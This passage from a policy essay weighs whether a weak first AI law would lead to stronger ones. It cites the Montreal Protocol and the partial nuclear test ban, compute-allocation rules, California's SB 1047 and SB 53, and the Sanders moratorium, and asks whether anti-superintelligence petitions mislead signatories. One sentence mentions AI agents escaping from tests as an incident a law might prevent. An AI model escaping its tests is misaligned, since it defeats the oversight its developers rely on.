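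### Whether a weak first law leads to a stronger one

Advocates of a strong law have to decide whether to accept a weak one first. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says even a partial or badly implemented version of Plan A would be useful and could grow into a better one. Mowshowitz names him among the people behind the plan, so he is partly defending his own work. MIRI's plan to adopt its agreement in stages also depends on partial measures leading to stronger ones, although MIRI expects chips to become harder to monitor in the meantime.

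Kokotajlo's list of first steps includes tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers. He also suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. If a company now used 60% for research (an invented figure), this rule would cut its research computing by two thirds and double what it had for customers. Such a law would slow the next model while giving people more use of the current one, so it might attract people who wouldn't support a pause. In November the AI Futures Project said verified disclosure of how companies use their computing power would be a promising first step. Eight days later it proposed slowing AI by reallocating that power.

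He now thinks America should regulate its own companies before inviting China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. Leahy and Alfour of ControlAI oppose restricting precursors in only one country, but they could still support national monitoring as a first step. Some PauseAI members want to halt AI at today's level, which leaves much less room for a gradual start.

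Both outcomes have precedents. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase the chemicals out, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward. Each tightening was easier because the treaty included regular scientific reviews and manufacturers were developing substitutes.

By contrast, the partial ban on nuclear testing weakened the pressure for a complete one. In 1963 America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. Radioactive fallout, which had frightened the public and created much of that pressure, fell sharply, but the ban let the arms race continue. A treaty against all tests didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still hasn't entered into force.

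A weak AI law could have the same effect if it prevented the incidents people notice, such as agents escaping from tests, without slowing the development of more capable models. A weak law would be more likely to lead to a stronger one if it established the inspectors and chip records that a later limit would need, and required Congress to review the rules on a fixed date. A federal law that stopped states from passing stricter ones would make a stronger law harder to pass later.

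Congress already has a milder draft to consider. The *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, describes a federal framework for governing frontier AI, with definitions of catastrophic risk, critical safety incidents and independent verification organisations. The framework could give a later regulator some of the institutions it needs, but it could also let legislators tell worried voters that they had dealt with the problem.

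Dean Ball thinks early rules can do harm because later rules tend to build on them, even after people understand the technology better. He opposed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but supports SB 53, the milder law that followed. Because SB 53 came after the stronger bill had failed, it doesn't show what would have happened if campaigners had asked for less at the start.

Plan A's supporters disagree about tactics too. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation?*, someone asked which bill to recommend to local representatives. One reply argued that Plan A is more complicated than a full shutdown and has more ways to fail, and that recent political momentum favoured the shutdown. Sanders's data centre moratorium would similarly stop construction first and let it resume only after Congress had passed protections. Companies would then have a reason to help those protections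 pass, whereas a weak first law would let them keep building and give them good reason to delay the next one.

### Whether an endpoint title misleads supporters

Critics can argue that these combined designs win support under false pretences, because someone who signs a petition against superintelligence may not expect a law that could take away a coding agent. A signatory like Johnnie Moore could fairly say that he had not agreed to such a law.

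One reply is that a law can be named for the harm it is meant to prevent and still restrict things that lead to that harm. Nobody is deceived when a law against drink-driving applies to drivers who haven't crashed. The 2025 statement also covered the development of superintelligence, not only the finished system. MIRI states on the first page of its proposal that the agreement would restrict the scale of AI training and some research.

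The headline of Sanders and Casar's September press release mentions both the ban and the pause, but the clause on precursors is much less prominent. It is missing from the release's list of what the bill would do and from their short summary of the bill. In his own statement, Casar does mention halting AI that develops new AI, and the release links to the bill's full text. But a supporter who read only the list would miss the provision most likely to affect software she already uses.

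The defence is strongest when a limit is necessary to prevent superintelligence. A compute threshold and a limit on automated AI research are both plausibly necessary. The data centre moratorium's conditions on electricity bills and sharing AI's wealth may be worthwhile, but they aren't necessary for that purpose, and campaigners who use signatures against superintelligence to promote them deserve more of the criticism.

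Campaigners could answer the charge by listing, next to the petition, which products people would lose, which would keep working, and when the limits would end. They would probably get fewer signatures. But the people who declined to sign might otherwise have withdrawn their support later, when opponents told them what the law contained and the campaign was counting on them for a vote in Congress.
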